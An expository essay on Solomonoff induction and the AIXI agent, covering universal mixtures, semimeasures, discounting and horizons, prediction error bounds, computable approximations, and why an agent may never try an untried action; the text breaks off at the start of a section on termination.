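# Solomonoff Induction and AIXI in Sequential Decisions: Long-Run Behaviour, Horizon Length and Escape from the Lowest Reward

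## The predictor, the agent and the quantities that describe them

Solomonoff induction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It starts from every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and updates the weights as data come in. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that keeps the same kind of weights over possible worlds and takes the action with the highest expected reward under them. It combines Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory. As Hutter explained in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* (2003), sequential decision theory dealt with agents that act in a known environment, and Solomonoff induction with passive prediction of an unknown one. No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, but researchers study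 them to find out what a learner with unlimited computing time could achieve in the long run and what would still go wrong.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and has pressed the left one a thousand times without receiving any reward. It can learn what the right button does only by pressing it. Until then, its choice depends on the weights it started with, how far ahead it counts reward, and whether receiving nothing is the worst possible outcome. A predictor does not have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whatever it forecasts.

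### Programs, complexity and the universal mixture

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape. For every Turing machine T, a universal Turing machine U has a program p, a string of bits, that makes it produce the same output as T on every input. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of tosses. No program computes K. As Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, one can only approach it from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs for the same string.

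No program that counts towards K is the beginning of another such program. The sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x is therefore at most 1, so these numbers can serve as weights that halve with each extra bit of complexity.

A hypothesis about a sequence is an assignment of probabilities. Write ν(x) for the probability that the sequence begins with the string x, whatever comes afterwards. (It is easy to take ν(x) for the probability of seeing x and then nothing more, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes a remark against that reading.) For an ordinary probability measure, ν(x) equals the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a. A semimeasure has to satisfy only

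ν(x) ≥ Σ_a ν(xa),

and the shortfall is the chance that the sequence stops at x. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example with binary sequences. The empty string gets probability 1, and every string of n bits, for n of at least 1, gets 2^(−n−1). The strings "0" and "1" then have probability 1/4 each, which leaves 1/2 for the case that no symbol ever appears. After the first symbol nothing more goes missing, and the sequence behaves like a fair coin for ever.

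The theory has to allow semimeasures because some programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can separate these programs from the ones that keep printing, so a complete list of hypotheses has to include both. The class that can be listed consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values an algorithm can approach from below, possibly without ever bounding the remaining error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes how they arise from machines that read random coin flips as input and write output, both in one direction only. For each machine, the probability that the output starts with x, as a function of x, is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from such a machine. A list of the machines is therefore a list of the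 hypotheses, and K(ν) is the complexity of the position of ν in that list.

The universal mixture is the weighted sum of them all:

ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(x), with w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)).

The universal prior for passive sequences is usually written M. Solomonoff's construction fed coin flips to a universal machine, so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x. The two constructions are equivalent for the purposes of the theory, though their values may differ. Other weights also work, since a universal prior is any assignment of positive weights to the whole class with a total of at most 1. The weights must be positive because a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the data are.

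After the predictor observes the string x, the weight of ν becomes w_ν · ν(x) / ξ(x). Suppose the hypothesis "fair coin" starts with weight 2^(−3) and "all ones" with 2^(−5), a ratio of four to one in favour of the coin. Each observed 1 halves that ratio. After two ones the weights are equal, and after twelve the ratio is 1,024 to one in favour of "all ones". ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least w_ν · ν(x) for every hypothesis ν in the class. The proofs of the error bounds for prediction use this inequality.

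### Actions, percepts and environments

At each step t, an agent takes an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t from its environment, consisting of an observation and a reward r_t. There are finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards range from 0 to 1. In the button example, the actions are "left" and "right", and the observation can be blank. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, after each history.

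An environment ν gives the probability of each percept from the history and the latest action, and μ stands for the true environment. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives

ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t),

the probability of a run of percepts when the agent takes those actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs. An environment assigns no probability to the actions themselves, which is why Leike avoids the older name "conditional" for these objects. Environments must also be chronological, which means that percepts do not depend on future actions: what the tenth press yields has the same probabilities whichever button the agent presses eleventh.

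Beyond this and computability, the theory assumes very little about the environment. Much of the literature on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, so that the same situations recur and an agent can average over its visits. Here the next percept may depend on the entire past. For example, an environment may contain a button that gives reward from its thousandth press onwards. The drawback, as Hutter observes, is that a complete history occurs at most once in an agent's lifetime, and nothing in the formalism marks two histories as similar. A more questionable assumption is that the agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through actions, which Leike calls the dualistic model. This suits a program that plays chess, but he concedes that it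 often fails for real agents, which are part of the world they act in.

The universal mixture carries over with little change. It is now

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t),

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. After a history h, the weight w(ν | h) of an environment is its starting weight times the probability it gave to the percepts in h, divided by the same probability under ξ.

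### Value and the definition of AIXI

A sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite. To keep it finite, the theory attaches to each step a discount weight γ_t that is not negative, and requires the weights to have a finite sum. Write Γ_t for the tail of that sum, γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) and so on. After a history h of t − 1 steps, the value of a policy π in an environment ν is

V^π_ν(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + … | h ],

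where E is the average over the futures that π and ν produce together. Division by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means full reward at every remaining step that carries weight, and a value of 0 means the lowest reward throughout. If no weight remains, so that Γ_t = 0, the value is 0 by convention. The same weights and the same normalised sum are still in use in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026).

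One can also compute the value one step at a time:

V^π_ν(h a_t) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_e ν(e | h a_t) · [ γ_t r_t + Γ_(t+1) V^π_ν(h a_t e) ].

Each possible percept e contributes its reward r_t and the value of what follows it, weighted by its probability. If the right button always gives reward 1 and the left always gives 0, then pressing right forever has value 1, and pressing left once before switching to right has value Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t. Delaying by one step therefore reduces the value by 1 − Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t.

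The optimal value V\*_ν(h) is the highest value that any policy attains after h. To find it, one alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts, in order of time, because a later action may respond to an earlier percept. The agent must look beyond the next reward. In Hutter's example of chess with a reward only for a won game, an agent that maximised just the next reward would play very badly.

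If the agent knew μ, it could follow a policy that is optimal in μ. Because it does not, AIXI uses the universal mixture ξ in place of μ. An AIXI is any policy that attains V\*_ξ(h) after every history h. Such a policy exists under the earlier assumptions that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum.

The value of a policy under ξ is the average of its values in the separate environments, each counted with its current weight:

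V^π_ξ(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V^π_ν(h).

The formula has no term that rewards exploration itself. The agent tries something new only when doing so raises its average reward across the weighted environments. Suppose only two environments remained. In one, of weight 1/100, the right button gives reward 1 at every press. In the other, of weight 99/100, pressing the right button once makes every reward 0 from then on, whatever the agent does next. The plan "press right from now on" has value 0.01. The agent therefore presses right if the left button always gives reward 0, but stays with the left button if it gives 0.02 at every press. A real universal mixture contains infinitely many environments whose weights change with the history, so this example settles nothing in general, but AIXI always makes a comparison of this form.

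AIXI can refer to more than one policy, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same optimal value under ξ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call this an argmax tie and allow the agent to break it in any way, so a claim about what AIXI does has to hold however ties are broken. Second, each universal prior has its own AIXI, because a different universal machine gives different values of K and hence different weights. Leike keeps the name for the weights 2^(−K(ν)), while Leike and Hutter apply it to any policy that is optimal under a universal mixture. The wider use is more convenient for asking how much the prior matters.

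### When the sequence ends

Environments in the class are semimeasures, so a sequence of percepts may stop. The value formula assigns no reward to the missing probability, so it implicitly treats a sequence that ends as receiving reward 0 from then on. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that every policy keeps its value when each environment that may stop is replaced by one that instead enters a permanent state with reward 0.

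An example from Wyeth and Hutter illustrates the rule (with rewards halved to fit the range from 0 to 1). Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives a reward of 1, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its t-th reward with probability 2^(−t), so the value is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Always taking action 1 has a higher value, 1/2, even though each reward is half as large.

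Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, but this interpretation is optional. Leike and Hutter treat semimeasures as mainly a technical device and say that their results do not depend on the interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next, and recover the standard value formula as a special case.

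The choice of reward range, however, can change which policies are optimal. With ordinary probability measures, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but with semimeasures it may not, because the reward after an ending stays at 0 while all the others move. Martin and colleagues show that when all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will seek a guaranteed ending if one is available. When rewards run from 0 to 1, an ending is exactly as bad as receiving the lowest reward for ever. The agent at the left button, which never gives a reward, would therefore lose nothing by pressing the right button, even if that ended everything.

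### How far ahead the agent looks

The model does not specify the discount weights, and in 2003 Hutter regarded the horizon as its only significant arbitrary choice. The simplest option is a fixed lifetime m, which gives equal weight to every step up to m and none to later steps. At step 991, an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps has ten rewards left to consider.

With a moving horizon, the agent counts the next h rewards equally at every step. If h is 10, it considers steps 1 to 10 at step 1 and steps 500 to 509 at step 500. No single list of weights γ_t produces this behaviour. At step 1, the agent plans its tenth action as though nothing came after it. At step 10, nine later rewards also count, so the agent may abandon that plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Assigning each step a fixed weight avoids this, because the relative importance of two future rewards then never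 changes.

Geometric discounting uses γ_t = γ^t for some factor γ between 0 and 1. Hutter motivates it by supposing that the agent survives each step with probability γ. At every point in the agent's life, a share γ^k of the total weight lies more than k steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, about 1% of the weight lies more than 459 steps ahead.

The effective horizon allows such schemes to be compared. For a small tolerance ε, it is the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t is at most ε, so rewards beyond that point can change the value by at most ε. At a tolerance of 1%, the geometric agent with factor 0.99 has an effective horizon of 459 steps at every step. For the agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it shrinks from 990 steps at step 1 to 99 at step 901. With weights of 1/t², it grows, staying at roughly 99 times the current step, or about 99,000 steps at step 1,000. Hutter saw some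 appeal in horizons that lengthen with age, and remarked that people of age k rarely plan much more than k years ahead. But some guarantees about long-run learning require the effective horizon to stay below a fixed bound, so they don't cover agents whose horizon keeps growing in this way.

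## What Solomonoff induction achieves when it only predicts

A predictor, unlike an agent, does not have to choose a horizon. If a computable measure μ generates the sequence, the total error of the universal mixture ξ over the infinite sequence has a finite bound proportional to K(μ), the complexity of μ. The proof is short, and many of the later results about agents reuse its first step.

### Why the total error is finite

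Write x_<t for the symbols before step t, and ξ(a | x_<t) for the probability that ξ gives to the symbol a at step t. The proof starts from the inequality that a mixture satisfies for each of its hypotheses,

ξ(x) ≥ w_μ · μ(x) for every string x.

Mathematicians call this property dominance. The data may be less probable under ξ than under μ, but by at most a factor of 1/w_μ, however long the string becomes.

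Now take logarithms and average over the strings of length n that μ generates. The result is a relative entropy,

D_n = E[ ln( μ(x_1…x_n) / ξ(x_1…x_n) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w_μ).

It measures how much more a forecaster loses by using ξ instead of μ, if the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that occurred (the log loss). The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, so the logarithm turns D_n into a sum over steps. The term for step t is the expected value of

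d_t = Σ_a μ(a | x_<t) · ln( μ(a | x_<t) / ξ(a | x_<t) ).

For any two forecasts, the squared differences between them, summed over the symbols, come to at most d_t. This is a standard inequality, which Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use in the same role. Adding up all the steps gives

Σ_t E[ Σ_a ( μ(a | x_<t) − ξ(a | x_<t) )² ] ≤ ln(1/w_μ) = K(μ) · ln 2.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, credit this bound to a paper that Solomonoff published in 1978. They state it for M, which adds a constant. (One can treat the probability missing from ξ as an extra symbol that μ never produces, so the bound holds for semimeasures too.)

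The forecasts of ξ therefore converge to those of μ with probability one under μ. A non-negative quantity with a finite average is finite with probability one, and an infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms tend to zero.

If the shortest description of μ takes 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3. In a binary sequence, a forecast that is off by 0.1 for one symbol is also off by 0.1 for the other, so it adds 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the total. The expected number of steps with an error of at least 0.1 is therefore at most 69.3/0.02, or about 3,470, in an infinite sequence. For errors of at least 0.01, the limit is about 347,000 steps. If the description took 200 bits, both limits on the number of steps would double.

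### Wrong guesses and late surprises

When μ is deterministic, it generates a single computable sequence, and a stronger bound holds without the square. The number 1 − p never exceeds ln(1/p), so

Σ_t ( 1 − ξ(x_t | x_<t) ) ≤ Σ_t ln( 1/ξ(x_t | x_<t) ) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

In the 100-bit example, the probabilities that ξ gives to incorrect next symbols add up to at most 69.3 over the whole sequence. A predictor that always guesses the most probable next symbol under ξ makes at most 100 mistakes. At each mistake, the correct symbol had probability at most 1/2, so 101 mistakes would put the probability of the sequence under ξ below 2^(−100), which dominance rules out.

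With a noisy sequence, even a forecaster who knows μ guesses wrong. Hutter's loss bound compares the two forecasters. Let E be the expected number of wrong guesses, up to some step, by a forecaster who knows μ and always guesses the likelier symbol, and let E_ξ be the number for a forecaster who uses ξ in the same way. Take a binary sequence, and write p for the true probability of a 1 and q for its probability under ξ. The two guesses can differ only if p and q lie on opposite sides of 1/2 (or one of them equals 1/2). At such a step, using ξ raises the chance of a mistake by |2p − 1|, which is at most 2|p − q|. Exactly one of two opposite guesses is wrong, so the expected number of these steps is at most E + E_ξ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines this count with the bound D = K(μ) · ln 2 on the total squared error:

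E_ξ − E ≤ √( 2 (E + E_ξ) · D ).

Solving for E_ξ gives

E_ξ ≤ E + 2D + 2√(E · D).

With D = 69.3, if the informed forecaster makes 10,000 mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1,800 more. If the informed forecaster makes 1,000,000, the limit is about 16,800 more, an increase of under 2%. Hutter proved a bound of the same form for any loss that stays between 0 and 1 at each step.

These totals don't show when the errors occur. For computable sequences, Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the forecast at step n. Up to constant factors, the probability of error is 2^(−K(n)), and K(n) does not rise steadily with n. The number 1,000,000 probably has a shorter description than 982,093, so M gives a zero a higher probability after a million ones than after 982,093 ones. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as caution at simple numbers and point out that the probability is almost negligible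 in both cases.

A further bound takes account of the data already seen. After n symbols, the expected future error (they measure it by the squared Hellinger distance, another way to compare two forecasts) is at most

( K(μ | x_1…x_n) + K(n) ) · ln 2 + a constant,

where K(μ | x_1…x_n) is the length of the shortest description of μ for someone who already has the data. Their example is a sequence that repeats one image of a million bits. Before the first copy, the bound on the total error is proportional to a million. After one copy, the rest of μ amounts to "print that again", and the bound is small. If μ switches to something new after a long regular stretch, the description of the switch still counts in full.

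### Forecasts of the whole future

An agent's value depends on rewards many steps ahead, so the results about agents need more than accurate forecasts of the next symbol. On a sequence of all ones, Laplace's rule of succession learns to predict the next symbol but not the whole future. After n ones and no zeros, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (n+1)/(n+2), so its errors tend to zero and their squares have a finite sum. But the probability it gives to "only ones from now on" is an infinite product of such fractions, which is zero however many ones it has seen. This is because the rule spreads its weight evenly over all possible biases of a coin, which leaves no positive weight for the single hypothesis "always ones".

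Dominance excludes this kind of failure. For a deterministic μ, the numbers ξ(x_1…x_n) never increase with n and never fall below w_μ, so they approach a positive limit L. After n symbols, ξ gives the entire correct continuation the probability L/ξ(x_1…x_n), and this ratio tends to 1. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general theorem in 1962. If ξ dominates μ, then with μ-probability one

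sup_A | ξ(A | x_<t) − μ(A | x_<t) | → 0.

Here A ranges over all events concerning the infinite sequence, such as "a zero will appear eventually". The supremum is the largest disagreement between the two forecasts about any such event, and it tends to zero as the forecasts merge. Rathmanner and Hutter apply the result to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If μ gives a non-black raven probability zero, then the probability under M that none will ever appear tends to one, even if the observations are not independent.

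The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not imply that the weight of μ tends to one. If another hypothesis gives the same probabilities as μ to everything that happens, the data cannot distinguish the two, and both keep some of the weight.

### What a change of machine alters

All these bounds contain K(μ), which depends on the universal machine. Let U and V be two such machines. Some program of c bits makes U imitate V, so every description for V becomes a description for U that is at most c bits longer:

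K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

This is the invariance theorem, and its constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives the matching result for predictors. Running the c-bit program first gives M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x), so on any string the predictor based on U has a log loss at most c bits greater than the predictor based on V.

If K(μ) is 100 bits on V and c is 1,000 bits, the bound on total squared error for U is at most about 762, compared with 69.3 for V. The bound is still finite, so the predictions still converge, but AIXI's actions have no comparable guarantee.

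The imitation is essential, because the ability to print every string is not enough. Young considers a machine that copies its input to its output, and so can print any string. Given random input, it prints n zeros with probability only 2^(−n). A machine that prints nothing but zeros does so with probability 1, so no constant factor bounds the ratio between the two probabilities for all n.

The constant can be arbitrarily large. A universal machine might have a one-bit instruction for "ten zeros, then ones forever" and need thousands of bits for "zeros forever". After ten zeros, its predictor gives a high probability to a one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that the invariance theorem excludes little. For any given string, one can choose two machines so that the ratio between the probabilities they give it takes any value. Even for two fixed machines, there are sequences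 on which their predictions never come to agree, although the set of such sequences has probability zero under every computable measure.

Young proves that the predictors obtained by averaging over all universal machines are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff predictors. Averaging therefore only replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of weights on the machines.

### When no computable measure generates the data

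One guarantee needs no true hypothesis at all. Dominance holds for every ν in the mixture and every string x, so

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w_ν).

On any data, the log loss of ξ exceeds that of each competitor in the class by at most a fixed amount. If a coin's bias is an incomputable number, no hypothesis in the class describes the coin exactly. But Laplace's rule is computable and learns the bias, and the log loss of ξ exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the rule's complexity times ln 2.

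The bound is less useful when only part of a sequence follows a rule. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11 00…, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits may be arbitrary. A child soon learns to predict the even bits, but the convergence theorem does not apply if no computable measure generates the odd ones. Similarly, in online classification, a simple rule may determine the label of a handwritten character from its image, even though no simple process generates the images.

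Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, settled whether M learns such rules. The answer depends on the missing probability. The unnormalised predictor gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/M(x), and its two forecasts may add up to less than one. The normalised predictor divides by what remains,

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / ( M(x0) + M(x1) ).

Let f be a computable function that, for every string, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely often along a sequence and is always right, then the probability M_norm assigns to the correct bit tends to 1 at the places where f predicts.

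The proof concerns the programs that break the rule. An algorithm can run all programs and cut each output at the first bit that contradicts f. After the cut, each program prints one finite string, which makes it a program of the kind that K measures. The probability under M of a wrong continuation y is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)). Flipping the last bit of y changes its complexity by at most a constant, so the same estimate holds with the correct continuation in place of y. And along every infinite sequence, 2^(−K(x)) becomes vanishingly small compared with M(x). (Roughly, K has to pay for the place where the string ends, and M does not.)

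For the unnormalised predictor M, Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence of doubled bits on which the probability of the second bit in each pair does not converge to 1. They first build a string z after which M gives little probability to either next bit. For a given n, they start with a string and, whenever M gives one of its one-bit extensions a probability above 2^(−n), they append the other bit. Each step rules out at least 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the process must stop. Both extensions then have probability at most 2^(−n). But a program can compute z from n alone, so M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), which is far larger. Joining such strings together and doubling every bit gives the counterexample. The probability of the correct bit still stays above a positive constant, and normalisation restores convergence. Under a computable measure, the share of probability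 that M gives to neither next bit tends to zero with probability one, so normalisation rarely matters elsewhere.

The positive result gave no convergence rate and relied on an unpublished proof that 2^(−K(x))/M(x) tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of that proof. They instead used a game in which one player moves probability off the rule and the other moves it along the rule. A computable winning strategy for the second player defines a semimeasure that M dominates.

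Their theorems cover the normalised predictor and any rule that a program of k bits can check:

| Case | Bound on errors at the predictable bits |
|---|---|
| Any such rule, sum of squared errors | at most of order k⁴ · 2^(2k) |
| Any such rule, sum of plain errors up to step N | at most of order k² · 2^k · (log N)² · (log log N)² |
| Classification within a fixed computable time limit, sum of squared errors | at most of order k³ · (log k)⁴ |

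If the sum of squared errors is finite, the errors must converge to zero, so the first row also implies the 2011 convergence result. The drawback is that a factor of about 2^k multiplies each error directly, whereas in the central theorem the weight of the true hypothesis appeared inside a logarithm. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for rules in general.

The sum of plain errors can have no fixed bound. For some computable rule, there are infinitely many finite strings, of growing length N, on which the sum reaches at least the order of log N/(log log N)². This occurs even in classification where the correct label is always 0, because the predictor must forecast the inputs along with the labels. But for a fully computable sequence, the sum stays below K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov find that the sum also stays below a constant if the predictor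 takes the inputs as given, as the double bar indicates for an agent's actions.

### Predictors that a computer can run

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of inductive logic. An algorithm can compute the predictor's forecast for the next bit, output a bit to which the forecast gives probability at most 1/2, and repeat. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on the resulting sequence. A universal predictor must therefore be incomputable. Sterkenburg adds that an algorithm can approximate M from below, but not the forecasts M(xb)/M(x). It can approximate the forecasts only in the limit, and a later estimate may be further off than an earlier one.

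Rathmanner and Hutter regard M as a standard to approximate, and compare it with a complete search of the game tree in chess. Nobody can carry out such a search, but it defines perfect play, and programs that search a small part of the tree play very well. Rathmanner and Hutter even suggest that Solomonoff's work solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

The comparison does not settle which properties an approximation keeps. Two computable approximations may fail on different sequences, with one giving positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. Then they do not dominate each other, so the merging theorem no longer applies and they may disagree forever. Sterkenburg reports a dilemma that critics have drawn from this. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that the predictors agree in the long run. But they answer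 the objection that the predictors are incomputable by recommending approximations, which need not agree in the long run. A defender could reply that an approximation is only a way to calculate the probabilities given by the ideal prior. It is then unclear what would make it true that a physical reasoner holds that prior rather than the computable one it acts on.

Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simple hypotheses contributes anything to convergence, because convergence follows from dominance, which needs only positive weights. A plain mixture of all computable measures would also converge, and it would avoid semimeasures. He also argues that the advice to approximate M rules out no computable method, because one can always design a universal machine that makes a given method count as an approximation. In his view, every usable method rests on restrictive assumptions, and researchers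 do better to examine those assumptions than to appeal to a universal standard.

He is right about convergence in the limit. The weights do matter for the number of errors before then, because the bound on errors is ln(1/w_μ), which is smaller for hypotheses with more weight. But the weights depend on the choice of machine, so this reply makes that choice more important.

Li and Teng calculated how much error an approximation can add. Let ρ be a predictor whose expected log loss, on sequences that ξ generates, is within η bits of the lowest possible. (They have in mind neural networks that learn to predict sequences from many sources.) In every environment μ in the mixture, the total squared error of ρ is at most about

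1.1 · ( log₂(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ ).

The first term is the familiar one, and the second is the gap η multiplied by roughly 2^K(μ). For η = 0.001, the second term is about 1 when K(μ) is 10 bits and about 10^27 when K(μ) is 100 bits.

The worst-case bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Suppose a string y has a tiny probability q under ξ, and ρ matches ξ everywhere except in the N steps after y, where it gives each bit probability 1/2. This change adds at most qN bits of loss on average, because y almost never occurs. But in a deterministic environment that begins with y, ρ makes a squared error of 1/2 at each of those steps, and N can be as large as η/q. Li and Teng prove that the error is of this order in infinitely many environments. Averaged over environments according to the prior, however, the approximation adds an error only of order η. If the test environments come from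 another prior, whose weights are at most C times the original ones, the bound is of order log C + C · η. A predictor can therefore do well on typical sequences but very badly in an environment to which the prior gives little weight.

Putnam's argument limits where these guarantees apply. A computable predictor makes a squared error of at least 1/2 at every step of its own diagonal sequence, so its total error is infinite. The bound would make that total finite if η were finite, so no computable predictor stays within a finite η of the universal mixture over an infinite sequence. A computable predictor can do so over a fixed number of steps, but the η it needs eventually grows in proportion to that number, at a rate that may be as small as the weight of the diagonal sequence.

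## What changes when the agent's actions select the data

The guarantees for prediction rely on the predictor receiving the same data whatever it forecasts. But an agent sees only what follows the action it takes, so it doesn't observe what another action would have led to.

A predictor can ignore the difference between two hypotheses that give the same forecasts for everything that ever happens. An agent cannot ignore it, because the hypotheses may predict different results for an action it has never taken, and its best choice may depend on which of them is true.

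### What AIXI learns about its own policy

Along the path that the agent actually takes, the guarantees for prediction carry over. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains this with an outside observer who watches the agent and predicts the whole history. The observer knows the policy π and is uncertain only about the environment. For each environment ν, it considers the distribution

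ν^π(h) = (the probability that π takes the actions in h) × ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t),

and gives it the starting weight w_ν. The probabilities of the actions are the same under every hypothesis, so they cancel when the observer updates, and its weights always equal the agent's. The observer chooses nothing, which makes it an ordinary predictor of a sequence.

Leike uses the same idea to prove a theorem about value. Let μ be any environment in the class and π any policy, and let the two together produce the history h. Then, with probability one,

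V^π_ξ(h) − V^π_μ(h) → 0 as h grows.

The proof begins with dominance. Since ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) is at least w_μ times the same probability under μ, multiplying both sides by the probability of the actions gives

ξ^π(h) ≥ w_μ · μ^π(h).

By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the forecasts of ξ^π and μ^π therefore merge. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event in the rest of the history. Merging means that D tends to zero. The value is the average of the discounted reward sum divided by Γ_t, a quantity between 0 and 1. Its averages under ξ^π and μ^π differ by at most D, so the difference between the two values also tends to zero.

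AIXI's own policy is one possible π, so the reward AIXI expects from its policy converges to the reward the policy actually yields. According to Leike, Hutter proved a weaker form of this result in 2005, as Theorem 5.36 of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter's version establishes convergence on average over histories, whereas Leike's establishes it for almost every history. The bound on total squared error also applies to AIXI's forecasts of its own percepts.

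The proof needs the agent's forecasts of the whole future to merge with the true probabilities. Suppose an agent uses Laplace's rule to predict a world that only ever produces ones, where each 1 brings a reward of 1 and a 0 would end all further reward. After n ones, the rule assigns probability (n+1)/(n+m+1) to the next m symbols all being ones. With geometric discounting, the estimated value tends to the true value of 1, but with weights of 1/t², whose effective horizon grows in proportion to n, it stays near 1/2. AIXI avoids this error under any discounting with a finite sum, because its mixture dominates the true environment μ. Leike's results for weaker learners require a bounded effective horizon. For the speed prior, which gives programs less weight the longer they run, he shows only that the error, averaged over time, tends to zero, and only in environments that an algorithm can estimate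 in polynomial time.

### Why an untried action can stay unknown

The theorem compares two values of the same policy, the one that produced the data. Leike warns that this policy's value in the true environment, V^π_μ, may remain far below the optimal value V\*_μ. Another policy may be better there, but an agent that expects less from that policy may never try it, and so never learn that it is better.

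Take the earlier button example and call its two environments A and B. In A, of weight 1/100, the right button always gives reward 1. In B, of weight 99/100, pressing it once makes every later reward 0. The left button gives 0.02 in both. After any history h, the ratio of their weights is

w(A | h) / w(B | h) = (w_A / w_B) · Π_k [ A(e_k | history, a_k) / B(e_k | history, a_k) ].

The product has one factor per step. While the agent presses left, A and B give every percept the same probability, so each factor is exactly 1. After a million left presses the ratio of their weights is still 1 to 99, although a single press of the right button would show which of the two is the true one. In a larger mixture, percepts from pressing left may rule out other environments and so raise both weights, but they cannot change their ratio.

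Suppose A is the true environment. AIXI expects a reward of 0.02 from each press of the left button and receives it, so its estimate of its own value is correct from the first step, even though it could have achieved a value of 1.

AIXI makes no error of calculation here. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that

V\*_ξ ≤ Σ_ν w_ν · V\*_ν.

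The right-hand side is the average value for agents that learn which environment they are in before they act. In the button example it is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298, compared with 0.02 for AIXI. The information would be worth 0.0098, but AIXI can get it only by pressing the right button, which destroys all future reward in the more probable environment, so AIXI is correct, given its weights, not to press it.

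A policy that sometimes acts at random learns more. Suppose π presses the right button with probability p after the history h. Both ξ^π and μ^π give that press probability p, so the error in the estimated value of pressing right and then continuing with π is at most D/p. If p stays at 1/100, the error is at most 100·D, which tends to zero as D does. There is no such bound when p is zero. AIXI can always choose its actions without randomness, and then p is zero for every action except the one it takes.

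An information-seeking agent can learn better because it ignores reward and maximises the amount it expects to learn about which environment it is in. In the example, pressing left would teach it nothing, while pressing right would resolve all of its remaining uncertainty, about 0.08 bits. It would therefore press right at once, even though this would probably leave it without reward forever. Leike reports that such agents also learn the value of actions they do not take.

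Another solution is to give the agent a mentor. The 2020 paper on curiosity studies an agent called Mentee, whose forecasts become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's, so it eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor. Accurate forecasts for its own policy alone would not be enough, because the agent could not determine that the mentor's policy was better.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the bias of AIXI's prior can last indefinitely. This is why a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a poor policy, and why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in general.

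### What a survivor learns about death

The clearest illustration concerns actions that may end the interaction. Martin and colleagues write

L_ν(h a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h a)

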